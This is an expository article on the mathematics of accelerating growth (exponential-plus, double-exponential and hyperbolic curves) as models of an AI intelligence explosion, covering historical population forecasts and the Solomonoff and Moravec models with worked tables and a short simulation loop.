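# Exponential-plus and double-exponential growth as models of an intelligence explosion

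## What happens when a growth rate itself grows

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster or better still. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It is an open question whether progress would then settle at a new steady pace, keep accelerating, or reach a limit. Since 1960, mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and forecasters have written equations for self-reinforcing growth, at first for human population and later for computers and AI. Three curves recur in that work, and in all of them a quantity's percentage growth per month or year keeps rising. The curves differ in how that percentage rises, which determines whether the quantity is very large after a given time or, in theory, infinite.

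The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", with human intelligence left far behind. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the process has to iterate, with each machine building the next, a step Good left implicit.

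Good had sketched the same sequence a few years before, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money a baby Newton. They would educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good guessed that the date would be 1978. A note to the essay defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Growth at a high but constant rate would meet that definition, so making a forecast from Good's argument requires choosing an equation.

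### Growth rate and doubling time

In this section, A is capability, meaning whatever quantity a model tracks, such as computing power per dollar, the efficiency of software, or the length of task that an AI system can complete. The amount A gains per unit of time is dA/dt. The growth rate g is that amount divided by the current level, g = (dA/dt)/A. For example, a fund that holds £1,000 and gains £100 a month has a growth rate of 10% a month, and so does one that holds £10 and gains £1 a month.

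Under exponential growth, capability A grows at a constant rate g, so A = A₀ exp(gt), where A₀ is capability at the start, t is the time since then, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) to the power x. Growth compounds continuously, so a rate of 10% a month adds 10.5% over a whole month. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. At 10% a month, capability doubles every 6.93 months, whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

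The growth rate g is the slope of the logarithm of A, even when g changes over time. The logarithm at any date therefore equals its starting value plus the area under the graph of g up to that date. Once we choose a shape for g, we can calculate this area and find the curve for A.

### Three ways for the rate to rise

Suppose the rate rises by the same amount every month. Then g = g₀ + at, where g₀ is the rate at the start and a is the monthly addition. The area under this sloping line is a rectangle, g₀t, with a triangle, at²/2, on top of it, so

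A = A₀ exp(g₀t + at²/2).

This is exponential-plus growth.

Suppose instead that the rate rises by the same percentage every month. Then g = g₀e^(bt), where b is the growth rate of the growth rate. The area is now (g₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1), and

A = A₀ exp[(g₀/b)(e^(bt) − 1)].

One exponential sits inside another, hence the name double-exponential growth.

Hyperbolic growth starts from a different place. Its equation fixes no timetable for g and ties the speed of growth to the level already reached:

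dA/dt = kA^r, with r above 1.

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. An equation of this type is a feedback law. At r = 1 it gives plain exponential growth. Above 1, a doubling of A more than doubles the speed, so the growth rate, kA^(r−1), climbs as A climbs. The solution is

A = A₀(1 − t/t∗)^(−1/(r−1)), with t∗ = 1/[(r − 1)g₀],

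where g₀ is again the growth rate at the start. As t approaches the date t∗, the bracket shrinks to zero and A passes every finite value. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It is a property of the equation, and a real process that had followed the curve for a while would have to leave it before t∗.

Whether a quantity becomes infinite by a fixed date depends on how long each small gain takes. A gain of size dA takes a time of dA divided by the current speed, and the time needed to reach infinity is the sum of these times. Hoel and Meo (2026), in *A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs*, write the date of the singularity as this sum, the integral of 1/speed from the starting level to infinity. For exponential growth the sum has no limit, since there are infinitely many doublings ahead and each takes the same time. Under a feedback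 law with r above 1, the later terms shrink so fast that the sum is finite.

"Exponential-plus" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Most authors call all three curves "superexponential", often without distinguishing between them. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a fast takeoff as "superexponential or hyperbolic growth, where the growth rate itself increases over time". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software intelligence explosion by a growth rate that keeps rising at a sustained proportional rate, as it does in double-exponential growth, and adds that a finite-time singularity would work equally well as the definition. The two conditions coincide in that model but not in general, because a double exponential meets the rising-rate condition and is still finite at every date.

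Ord's definition of superexponential growth also requires more than a rising growth rate. A must eventually overtake every exponential, however steep, so its growth rate must eventually exceed every fixed level. A rate that rises forever from 10% a month towards a cap of 50% doesn't qualify, because A never catches an exponential that grows at 50% a month from the start.

### Twelve months on each curve

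Every curve starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a month. That rate stays constant on the exponential, rises by 10 percentage points a month on the exponential-plus curve (a = 0.1), and doubles every month on the double exponential (b = 0.693). The hyperbola follows dA/dt = 0.1A² (r = 2), so its formula reduces to A = 10/(10 − t).

| Curve | Month 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
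|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.11 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Exponential-plus | 1.16 | 2.1 | 11 | 141 | about 4,450 |
| Double-exponential | 1.16 | 2.7 | about 8,900 | about 10^32 | more than 10^256 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.11 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 | none: infinite at month 10 |

The exponential-plus figure for month 6 is exp(0.1 × 6 + 0.05 × 36) = exp(2.4), or about 11. In the double-exponential case, the growth rate has doubled twelve times by month 12, to about 410 per month (41,000%). The area under the rate curve is then about 591, which gives a growth factor of exp(591), or more than 10^256. The observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms, so the curve stops describing anything physically possible well before the end of the year, even though it stays finite and has no singularity.

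For the first nine months, the hyperbola is by far the slowest of the three accelerating curves, reaching only 10 at month 9. It overtakes the exponential-plus curve less than a day before month 10, and the double exponential with about 10^−63 of a month left, which is far too short for anything to happen. The equation does become infinite at month 10, but for most purposes, someone living through the first nine months would have found the double exponential more extreme.

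That ranking depends on the numbers chosen for a, b and r. If the double exponential's rate doubled every year instead of every month, A would be 5.6 at month 12, compared with 4,450 on the exponential-plus curve, and the double exponential would take about eight years to catch up. The type of curve determines which is larger in the long run, but the crossover may come after any date of interest.

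Ord uses an example very close to the exponential-plus row, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), where 0.05 is a/2 from the table, and stays finite at every date. The three rising percentages are evidence of acceleration, but they do not, on their own, indicate whether a singularity will follow. Someone who knew only the law dA/dt = kA^r would mistake this series for the start of hyperbolic growth, because all superexponential growth under that law is hyperbolic.

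### What the doubling times do

Doubling times separate the curves more cleanly than the levels do. When the growth rate is changing, ln 2 divided by the current g gives the time that a doubling would take if the rate froze at its present value. On the exponential-plus curve this equals ln 2/(g₀ + at), which falls roughly as 1/t once the additions outweigh the starting rate. On the double exponential it is (ln 2/g₀)e^(−bt), an exponential decline. On the hyperbola it works out as (r − 1) ln 2 × (t∗ − t), a straight line that hits zero at t∗. In the worked example the doubling times, in months, are these:

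| Curve | Start | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Exponential-plus | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Double-exponential | 6.9 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.014 |
| Hyperbolic | 6.9 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 0.69 |

A forecaster with a good series of doubling times can plot them against calendar time. A straight line falling to zero points to hyperbolic growth, and the date where it meets the axis is the estimate of t∗. A line that is straight only when the doubling times are on a logarithmic scale points to double-exponential growth. Doubling times fall towards zero on all three curves but reach it at a finite date only on the hyperbola, so falling doubling times alone are not a sign of a singularity.

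The phrase "doubling times shrink by a fixed percentage" is ambiguous, because the shrinkage may be per month or per doubling. Growth is double-exponential if the percentage is fixed per month and hyperbolic if it is fixed per doubling. In the example, the hyperbola reaches 2 at month 5, 4 at month 7.5 and 8 at month 8.75, so the successive doublings take 5, 2.5 and 1.25 months. Each takes half as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds ten months, however many follow. *Positive Feedback, Memory and the Predictability of Earthquakes*, which applies the same mathematics to the run-up to large earthquakes, treats an infinite number of doublings in a finite time as the essence of a finite-time singularity.

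### The same formula with a minus sign

In the double-exponential formula, b can also be negative. The growth rate then shrinks by a fixed percentage each month, the term e^(bt) approaches zero, and A rises towards a ceiling of A₀ exp(g₀/|b|), where |b| is the absolute value of b. This is the Gompertz curve, named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who introduced the function in 1825 to describe human mortality. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a month, with the growth rate halving every six months, levels off at about 2.4.

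Rearranging the formula gives a growth rate of g₀ + b ln(A/A₀), so every doubling of capability changes the rate by the same amount. If b is positive, each doubling adds to the rate and growth is double-exponential. If b is negative, each doubling subtracts from the rate, which reaches zero after a set number of doublings, and growth stops there.

Cancer researchers have used the Gompertz curve for decades, and their findings are relevant to anyone who extrapolates growth. Laird (1964), in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth*, tested the common belief that tumours grow exponentially until they exhaust the host. Among tumours that researchers had followed through at least a hundredfold increase in size, nearly all slowed down continuously, with no appreciable period of growth at a constant rate. The Gompertz curve described them well. In one mouse lymphoma, the first doubling took 19.6 hours on the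 fitted curve, the second took 44% longer, and the curve allowed only about four and a half doublings in all. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* models miniature tumours grown from patients' cells, and its exact solution is the double-exponential formula above with the sign of b reversed.

*PIONEER* (2026), a statistical model for forecasting the results of ongoing cancer trials, includes a Gompertz slowdown because constant-rate growth systematically overpredicted tumour regrowth late in the forecast. A Gompertz curve levels off at an upper limit, but the fitted limit can be unrealistic. Laird judged the limits fitted to several rat tumours biologically meaningless. One tumour had a theoretical limit of 72,800 cubic centimetres but had reached 212 when the rat died. The curve fitted Laird's data, but those data were too far from the plateau to determine its height.

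### Simulating the curves

Few models of an intelligence explosion are simple enough to solve with a formula, so their builders usually let a computer advance them in small steps. The simplest recipe is Euler's method. For the exponential-plus example it needs only a short loop:

```
A = 1
t = 0
h = 1                  # length of one step, in months
while t < 12:
    g = 0.1 + 0.1*t    # growth rate at this moment
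    A = A + g*A*h      # add the gain over one step
    t = t + h
```

For the hyperbola, the line for the rate becomes `g = 0.1*A`, and the rest stays as it is.

The loop makes an error at every step because it applies the speed at the start of the step to the whole step. It misses both the growth on top of growth within the step and the rise in the rate. With steps of a month, the exponential-plus loop multiplies 1.1 by 1.2, by 1.3 and so on up to 2.2, and ends at 310, while the true figure is 4,447. Steps of a tenth of a month give about 2,980, and steps of a hundredth about 4,260. Hoel and Meo show that Euler's method always lags behind the true curve wherever speed rises with the level, so a modeller who takes large steps through an accelerating process will understate it. The usual check is to halve the step and see whether the answer changes.

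On the hyperbola, the error changes the kind of growth as well as its size. At month 10, where the true curve is infinite, monthly steps give 6.1, steps of a tenth of a month give about 30, and steps of a hundredth give about 190. No fixed step, however small, gives infinity because, as Ord explains, only finitely many steps fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount to a finite number. The loop also continues past month 10, where the equation has no solution. With monthly steps it reaches about 20 at month 12, 400 at month 14 and 26 million at month 16. By then each step very nearly squares A, which doubles the number of digits every month, so the program produces double-exponential growth instead of hyperbolic growth.

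The monthly loop prints "infinity" at month 22 because the value exceeds the largest number the computer's standard format can hold, about 1.8 × 10^308. A different step length would change when this happens.

The remedy is to shorten the steps as the curve steepens. *The Fujita exponent for finite difference approximations* (2024) works through one such rule for the equation dy/dt = y^p, the feedback law above with k = 1, setting the length of each step so that y grows by the same percentage every time. In the worked example, with a gain of 10% per step, the first step lasts one month, the second 1/1.1 of a month, the third 1/1.21, and the infinite series adds up to 11 months. With a gain of 1% per step, the sum is 10.1 months, close to the true 10. Ord's own model depends on whether the real loop from one AI system to its successor can keep shortening in this way.

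Because no computer can perform infinitely many steps, Hoel and Meo's method stops the run at a high threshold, chosen so that the time left before the singularity is smaller than the error the user will accept. In the example, the time left from any level A is 10/A months, so a run that halts at A = 1,000 stops a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours, before the singularity. The method also shortens its steps as A rises, which is meant to make each step's error shift the estimated date by about the same amount. Hoel and Meo calculate that uniform steps need more computation for the same accuracy, and that the difference grows as the user asks for a more precise date.

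### How alike the curves look at the start

The curves in the worked example diverge within a few months because their growth rates increase at very different speeds. A fairer comparison starts each curve at a rate of 10% a month that at first rises by one percentage point a month. This requires a = 0.01 for the exponential-plus curve and b = 0.1 for the double exponential. The hyperbola already meets both conditions.

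| Curve | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-plus | 1.41 | 2.18 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Double-exponential | 1.42 | 2.28 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Hyperbolic | 1.43 | 2.50 | 10 | infinite |

At month 3, the highest of the three curves is 1.2% above the lowest. By month 10, one has reached infinity and the others are still below 6. The growth rates diverge slightly sooner than the levels (at month 3 they are 13.0%, 13.5% and 14.3% a month), but an analyst has to estimate them from differences between successive measurements, which noise affects more.

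Researchers who study financial bubbles have met the same difficulty. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) recommends first plotting prices on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line and an upward bend is the first visible sign of faster growth, and then running rigorous statistical tests. The bend shows that the growth rate is rising, but all three curves bend this way. *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012) used experimental markets, where prices are much less noisy than on a stock exchange. Its models detected positive feedback in those prices, but it notes that a bubble with constant growth and one with feedback can be indistinguishable early on.

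Hyperbolic growth is also hard to spot because it is gentler than exponential growth for most of its course and becomes steeper only near the end. *Financial bubbles* (2014) calls this deceptive. The hyperbola in the table goes from 1 to 10 in nine months. At month 6 it is at 2.5, while an exponential joining the same two points is at 4.6.

All these comparisons also assume that the forecaster knows the starting rate exactly. An error of one percentage point in that rate changes A at month 3 by 3%, which is more than the entire gap between the three curves.

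## World population: a curve that was due to reach infinity in 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They had fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of world population estimates, and the date in the title was its finite-time singularity. The date was also von Foerster's birthday. According to *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (Time, 1960), he did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to draw attention to the problem of population growth. The fit was still real statistics, and the period up to its predicted date has now ended.

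### The fitted equation

Biologists usually assume that each extra individual slightly lowers a population's growth rate, so that numbers level off, as they do for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be an exception because they communicate. They reasoned that people who can form coalitions stop competing with one another and play, in game-theory terms, a two-person game against nature, which a bigger coalition plays better. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people N, in proportion to N^(1/k), and estimated k from the data. This is the feedback law dA/dt = kA^r with N in place of A and r = 1 + 1/k, where the k in r is von Foerster's k, not the constant in the feedback law.

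They gathered 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958, dropped any that seemed merely to copy another, and chose the constants that made the squared errors smallest. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.990,

where t is the date in years. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Since k came out at 0.990, r is almost exactly 2. On this curve the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

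Von Foerster and his colleagues gave the singularity a margin of 5.5 years either way. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the formula backwards. It gives a plausible 200,000 people a million years ago but puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They replied that their assumption that people communicate loses its meaning that far back. They thus accepted that the law had not always held, but the date in the paper's title required it to hold for another 66 years.

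The long fit was also less reliable than a 7% error suggests. The equation gives about 95 million people for the year 1, but most modern estimates are between 170 and 300 million. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the series with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that growth began as a slow exponential and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The date depends on the exponent too, and Mokslas plius' *End of the world in 2026* finds that a singularity around 2100, with k at 1.17, also fits reasonably well. The margin of 5.5 years measured how far noise in the data could shift the date if the hyperbola was the right curve, and did not account for the possibility that the hyperbola was wrong or would stop fitting.

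### Forecast and outcome

The table compares the equation's mid-year values with the actual population, in billions. The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 are World Bank estimates from FRED's *Table Data*. The figure for 2000 is from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), and those for 2015 to 2025 are from StatisticsTimes' *World population*, which matches that UN revision. The UN projects a population of 8.3 billion for 2026.

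| Year | Fitted equation | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.68 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 |
| 2015 | 16.1 | 7.47 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.30 |

The equation gives a population of about 62 trillion on the day before the singularity, which would leave each person a little over two square metres of land. The paper predicted that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

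The forecast did well for more than thirty years before it failed. The demographer Harold Dorn had expected it to fail sooner, writing in *Science* in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability" (quoted in The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, 2026). The economist Javier Birchenall writes in an October 2026 *Science* essay that the hyperbola "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s (reported in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

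Commentators disagree about when population fell behind the curve. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), puts it at about 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the singularity. Actual and predicted population were close at that point, so revisions to the population figures are enough to move the crossing by a year or so.

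The growth rate showed that the equation was failing long before the population level did. It peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today* (2026), when the equation predicted only 1.6%, and this faster growth pushed population above the curve. By the late 1970s, actual growth had slowed to about 1.8% a year, while the equation predicted 2%. Population still stayed above the curve for another fifteen years or so because of the lead it had built up earlier.

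Demographers pointed out early on that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. That rules out an infinite population, but it does not test the forecast for 2000, because the equation's doubling time does not fall to nine months until 2025. Comparison with the fastest-growing countries is more useful. Somalia's population grows by 3.24% a year, according to UN-based figures in Sada El-Balad's *الإحصاء يعلن وصول سكان مصر لـ 108.6 مليون نسمة* (2026), and the equation implies that the whole world would be growing that fast by 1996.

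### Kremer's explanation: people, ideas and food

Von Foerster and colleagues explained the acceleration only loosely. The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His simplest model has three parts, where T is the level of technology.

Because land is fixed, output rises less than proportionally with population. Output is T × N^α, where α is below 1, so output per person falls as population grows.

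Population then adjusts to the food supply, as Thomas Malthus argued in 1798. When people have more than they need to subsist, their numbers grow until output per person falls back to subsistence. Population is therefore always as large as technology allows, which makes N proportional to T^(1/(1−α)). If α is one half, doubling technology supports four times as many people.

Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and any number of people can use an invention once it exists. Doubling the population therefore doubles the percentage growth rate of technology: dT/dt = qTN, where T is the level of technology, N is the population and q measures how inventive people are.

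Put together, these give

dN/dt = [q/(1 − α)]N².

More people produce more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, and the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. This is hyperbolic growth with r = 2, close to the exponent von Foerster and colleagues had fitted. In their equation, each additional billion people adds about half a percentage point to the annual growth rate.

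A match between two curves is weak evidence for a cause, and Kremer looked for a test that didn't depend on the shape of any growth curve. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas cut human populations off from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger groups should have advanced faster. The ranking by about 1500 matched this prediction. The combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. However, the test rests on only five cases, which differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

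### Where the loop broke

The second part of Kremer's model failed in the twentieth century, when output began to grow much faster than population and people had fewer children as they grew richer. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by having population growth rise with income in poor societies and fall with it in rich ones. In rich societies, extra output then raises living standards instead of adding people whose ideas would speed up growth further.

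The demographer Dean Spears, in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), traces the mistake to a misunderstanding of why the population had grown. Better sanitation, nutrition and medicine had kept more children alive, while birth rates had not been rising, and a death rate can fall only so far. Once most children survive, families tend to have fewer of them. Women's access to education, paid work and contraception lowered births further. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in the same article that von Foerster described population growth correctly just as that description stopped being accurate.

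The 1960 paper called for lower birth rates. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population constant by cutting the average family to just over two children, and predicted that this would be extraordinarily difficult. Sada El-Balad reports that the world average is now 2.23 children per woman. Some governments, including those of China and India, used coercion, but Spears argues that birth rates would probably have fallen without it.

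None of this was visible in the 24 estimates. Population totals do not show whether growth comes from rising births or falling deaths, although the two have very different futures. Spears says that specialists at the time knew the difference. The separate records of births and deaths could have corrected the forecast, but a better fit to the totals could not. Birchenall makes a related point in the essay that Nautilus reports: an observer in 200 BCE who extended the trend of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have predicted today's population by the year 1000.

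### One hyperbola or several exponentials

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson looks at world output instead of population and divides about two million years into three periods of steady exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode and every 909 years in the farming mode, and the doubling time for industry is 6.3 years. That is growth of 11% a year, which is faster than the world economy has achieved. The rate applies only to the industrial part of the model, and total output grows more slowly because industry needs what the older economy supplies. Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, but it matched the data less well.

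That comparison is not decisive. A model with three modes and transitions between them has more adjustable constants than a hyperbola, so we should expect it to fit more closely. The output figures for early periods are also largely inferred from rough population estimates. At a coarse scale the two descriptions look alike, since a series of exponentials, each much faster than the last, approximates a hyperbola.

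If growth is hyperbolic, it should speed up smoothly, whereas on Hanson's reading its rate should stay steady until something new starts a faster mode, with little sign of the change in the curve beforehand. The economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode brought a similar jump, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson treats this as a weak suggestion, and two transitions can hardly support more.

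The political scientist Rein Taagepera modelled population, technology and resources together. In his model, growth is hyperbolic or double-exponential depending on the conditions on technology and resources. To see how technology can make the difference, consider a simplified version in which resources keep pace and the growth rate of population is proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves at a rate proportional to population, each speeds up the other's growth, and population grows hyperbolically. If technology instead improves by a fixed percentage a year regardless of how many people there are, the growth rate of population also rises by a fixed percentage a year, and population follows a double exponential.

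### Could AI workers restore the loop?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues that AI could restart the acceleration by converting money into researchers. In his account, technological progress had depended on population, so hyperbolic growth ended when output no longer turned into more people and population growth slowed. Machines made up for only part of the loss. The SSC Podcast (2019) version labels the essay very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

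In Kremer's terms, AI workers would replace the broken link between rising output and a growing population. A richer society could build more computers and run more AI researchers on them, and their ideas would raise output again. Growth in the number of researchers would no longer depend on how many children parents choose to have, or on the two decades it takes to raise and educate a person. If the number of researchers, human and artificial, rose with technology as population once did, the equation for hyperbolic growth would apply again.

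That conclusion depends on several conditions. AI systems would have to do all of a researcher's work, because any part that only people could do would grow no faster than the number of people doing it. Firms would have to keep spending the proceeds on more computing, and chip factories and power stations would have to expand as fast as the spending. Research would also have to avoid steeply diminishing returns, since Kremer's model assumes that a given number of people raises technology by the same percentage however advanced it already is.

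The population record is limited evidence on any of these. It supports the idea that growth can accelerate for a long time while higher output leads to more inventors, although medicine was also cutting death rates in the centuries that the hyperbola fits best. It cannot show how readily money turns into useful AI research. In 1960, the link from output to people seemed to be the one that needed no checking. The corresponding link for AI runs through investment, chips and electricity, each of which can be measured separately from the growth curve.

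## Solomonoff and Moravec: machines that speed up their own improvement

The idea that money could buy researchers is much older than Alexander's essay. Solomonoff (1985) expressed it as a pair of equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls this "arguably the first formal mathematical model" of the technological singularity. Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. He is best known for a mathematical theory of prediction, and Grace Solomonoff (2026) tells its history in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*.

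### Money, machines and researchers

Solomonoff expected several milestones to come first. The earliest was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought was between 1 and 50 years away. Next would come machines that could work on their own improvement and read ordinary English, and then a machine about as good as a person at mathematics, science and industrial problems. Training the first such machine would be expensive, but copying its memory into a second would cost very little. From then on, the number of machine researchers would depend mainly on the price of hardware, which was halving about every four years.

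Let C be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also set to 1 at the start. Then

dC/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = mC.

In the first equation, R is annual spending on machine researchers. When R = 1, a year's budget at starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant m (he called it A) to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733 a year, so that people alone double x every four years. Once machines match people, C is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

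The two equations reduce to one. The second can be written dx/dt = mCx, and dividing it by the first gives dx/dC = mC/R. Adding up from C = 1 gives x = 1 + m(C² − 1)/(2R), and putting that back into the first equation gives

dC/dt = m(C² − 1)/2 + R.

When C is large, the C² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic with r = 2, as in Kremer's model of population. Growth explodes even though the budget stays constant, because each year the same money buys more researchers, who cut the price further.

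### Checking the dates

The time to the singularity is the integral of 1/speed from C = 1 to infinity. For the two larger budgets below, it equals (2/ms) arctan(s), where s² = 2R/m − 1. For the smallest, a logarithm replaces the arctangent. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg's survey from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, repeats Solomonoff's figures, but exact integration gives slightly earlier dates.

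| Annual spending R | Solomonoff's figure (years) | Exact integration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The differences are five to seven weeks. Solomonoff gives no method, but a step-by-step calculation would err in this direction because it lags behind an accelerating curve. The error is too small to affect his argument. Cutting the budget a hundredfold also has surprisingly little effect, making the time until the singularity less than five times as long. Each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time people would need without machine help to make a dollar buy ten times as much computing.

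Solomonoff's main example uses R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains' worth cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to $100 million by about 2025, and spending $10 million a year would then lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. These dates are based on hardware alone, on the assumption that the software is ready.

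Solomonoff didn't expect anything to become infinite, because infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped working. He called the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. He still thought that the community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. In his equations, it grows tenfold after 9.8 years but reaches a hundredfold only about six weeks before the singularity. His forecast therefore relies on the part of the curve where the equations are least believable, since by then computing power per dollar has risen almost 8,700-fold, on top of the thousandfold gain needed to start, and is doubling every two weeks.

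Solomonoff added two corrections that he expected to offset each other. A brain's worth of hardware might cost three to ten times more than he had assumed, but a single large machine might need far less capacity than ten thousand separate ones. Its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas human scientists have to put theirs into words.

In Ord's simpler version of the model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, and every doubling also doubles the speed of the researchers. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. In Solomonoff's own equations, doubling times shrink more slowly because machines keep the power they had when bought. Late in the process, each doubling of x takes about 29% less time than the last, instead of 50% less, which still makes the total time finite.

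### Where the researchers come from

Solomonoff's second equation can produce all the curves compared so far, depending on how C, the size of the community, changes. If the community stays the same size, x grows exponentially. If the budget is spent on hiring people, whose cost doesn't fall as computers improve, the community grows by the same number each year. The growth rate of x then rises by a fixed amount each year, which is exponential-plus growth. If the community instead grows by a fixed percentage each year, x follows a double exponential. The model produces a singularity only when improved computers become additional researchers.

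The table shows computing power per dollar in each case. In the cases where the community grows, it initially adds researchers at a rate of a tenth of its original size per year.

| Researchers | Growth of x | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Exponential | 2.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Same number added each year | Exponential-plus | 3.0 | 13 | 19 |
| 10% growth each year | Double-exponential | 3.1 | 20 | 32 |
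| Machines bought at falling prices | Hyperbolic | 3.3 | 116 | infinite |

After five years, the three accelerating cases are within about 10% of each other. Staff records would distinguish the cases sooner, because they show whether new researchers are people or machines.

### Moravec's equations for knowledge

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec set out to express Vernor Vinge's ideas in equations. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had used none in his 1993 essay on the singularity. Moravec assumes that each added unit of the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so V = exp(W).

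If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V and the solution is V = −1/t, which reaches a singularity as t rises to 0. Moravec thought it most realistic to assume that people keep contributing while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V and V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

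In this mixed model, the singularity comes with little warning. The growth rate of V is 1 + V, where 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers' contribution. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, progress is only 10% faster than it would be without them, but the singularity is about three and a half ordinary doubling times away, or about 14 years with Solomonoff's four-year doubling. When they contribute as much as people, it is one ordinary doubling time away, or 4 years.

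Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". It treats innovations as independent, so that a better sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit each multiply the benefit of the others. In practice, new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of it takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge (W) and speed (V). V = exp(√W) still produced a singularity, and growth became exponential only at V = W. V = W² would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rose in proportion to knowledge. The solution was then W = tan t, which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Sandberg describes these weaker links as concave, meaning that each extra unit of knowledge adds less speed than the last, but a link that stayed concave could not produce a singularity in this model.

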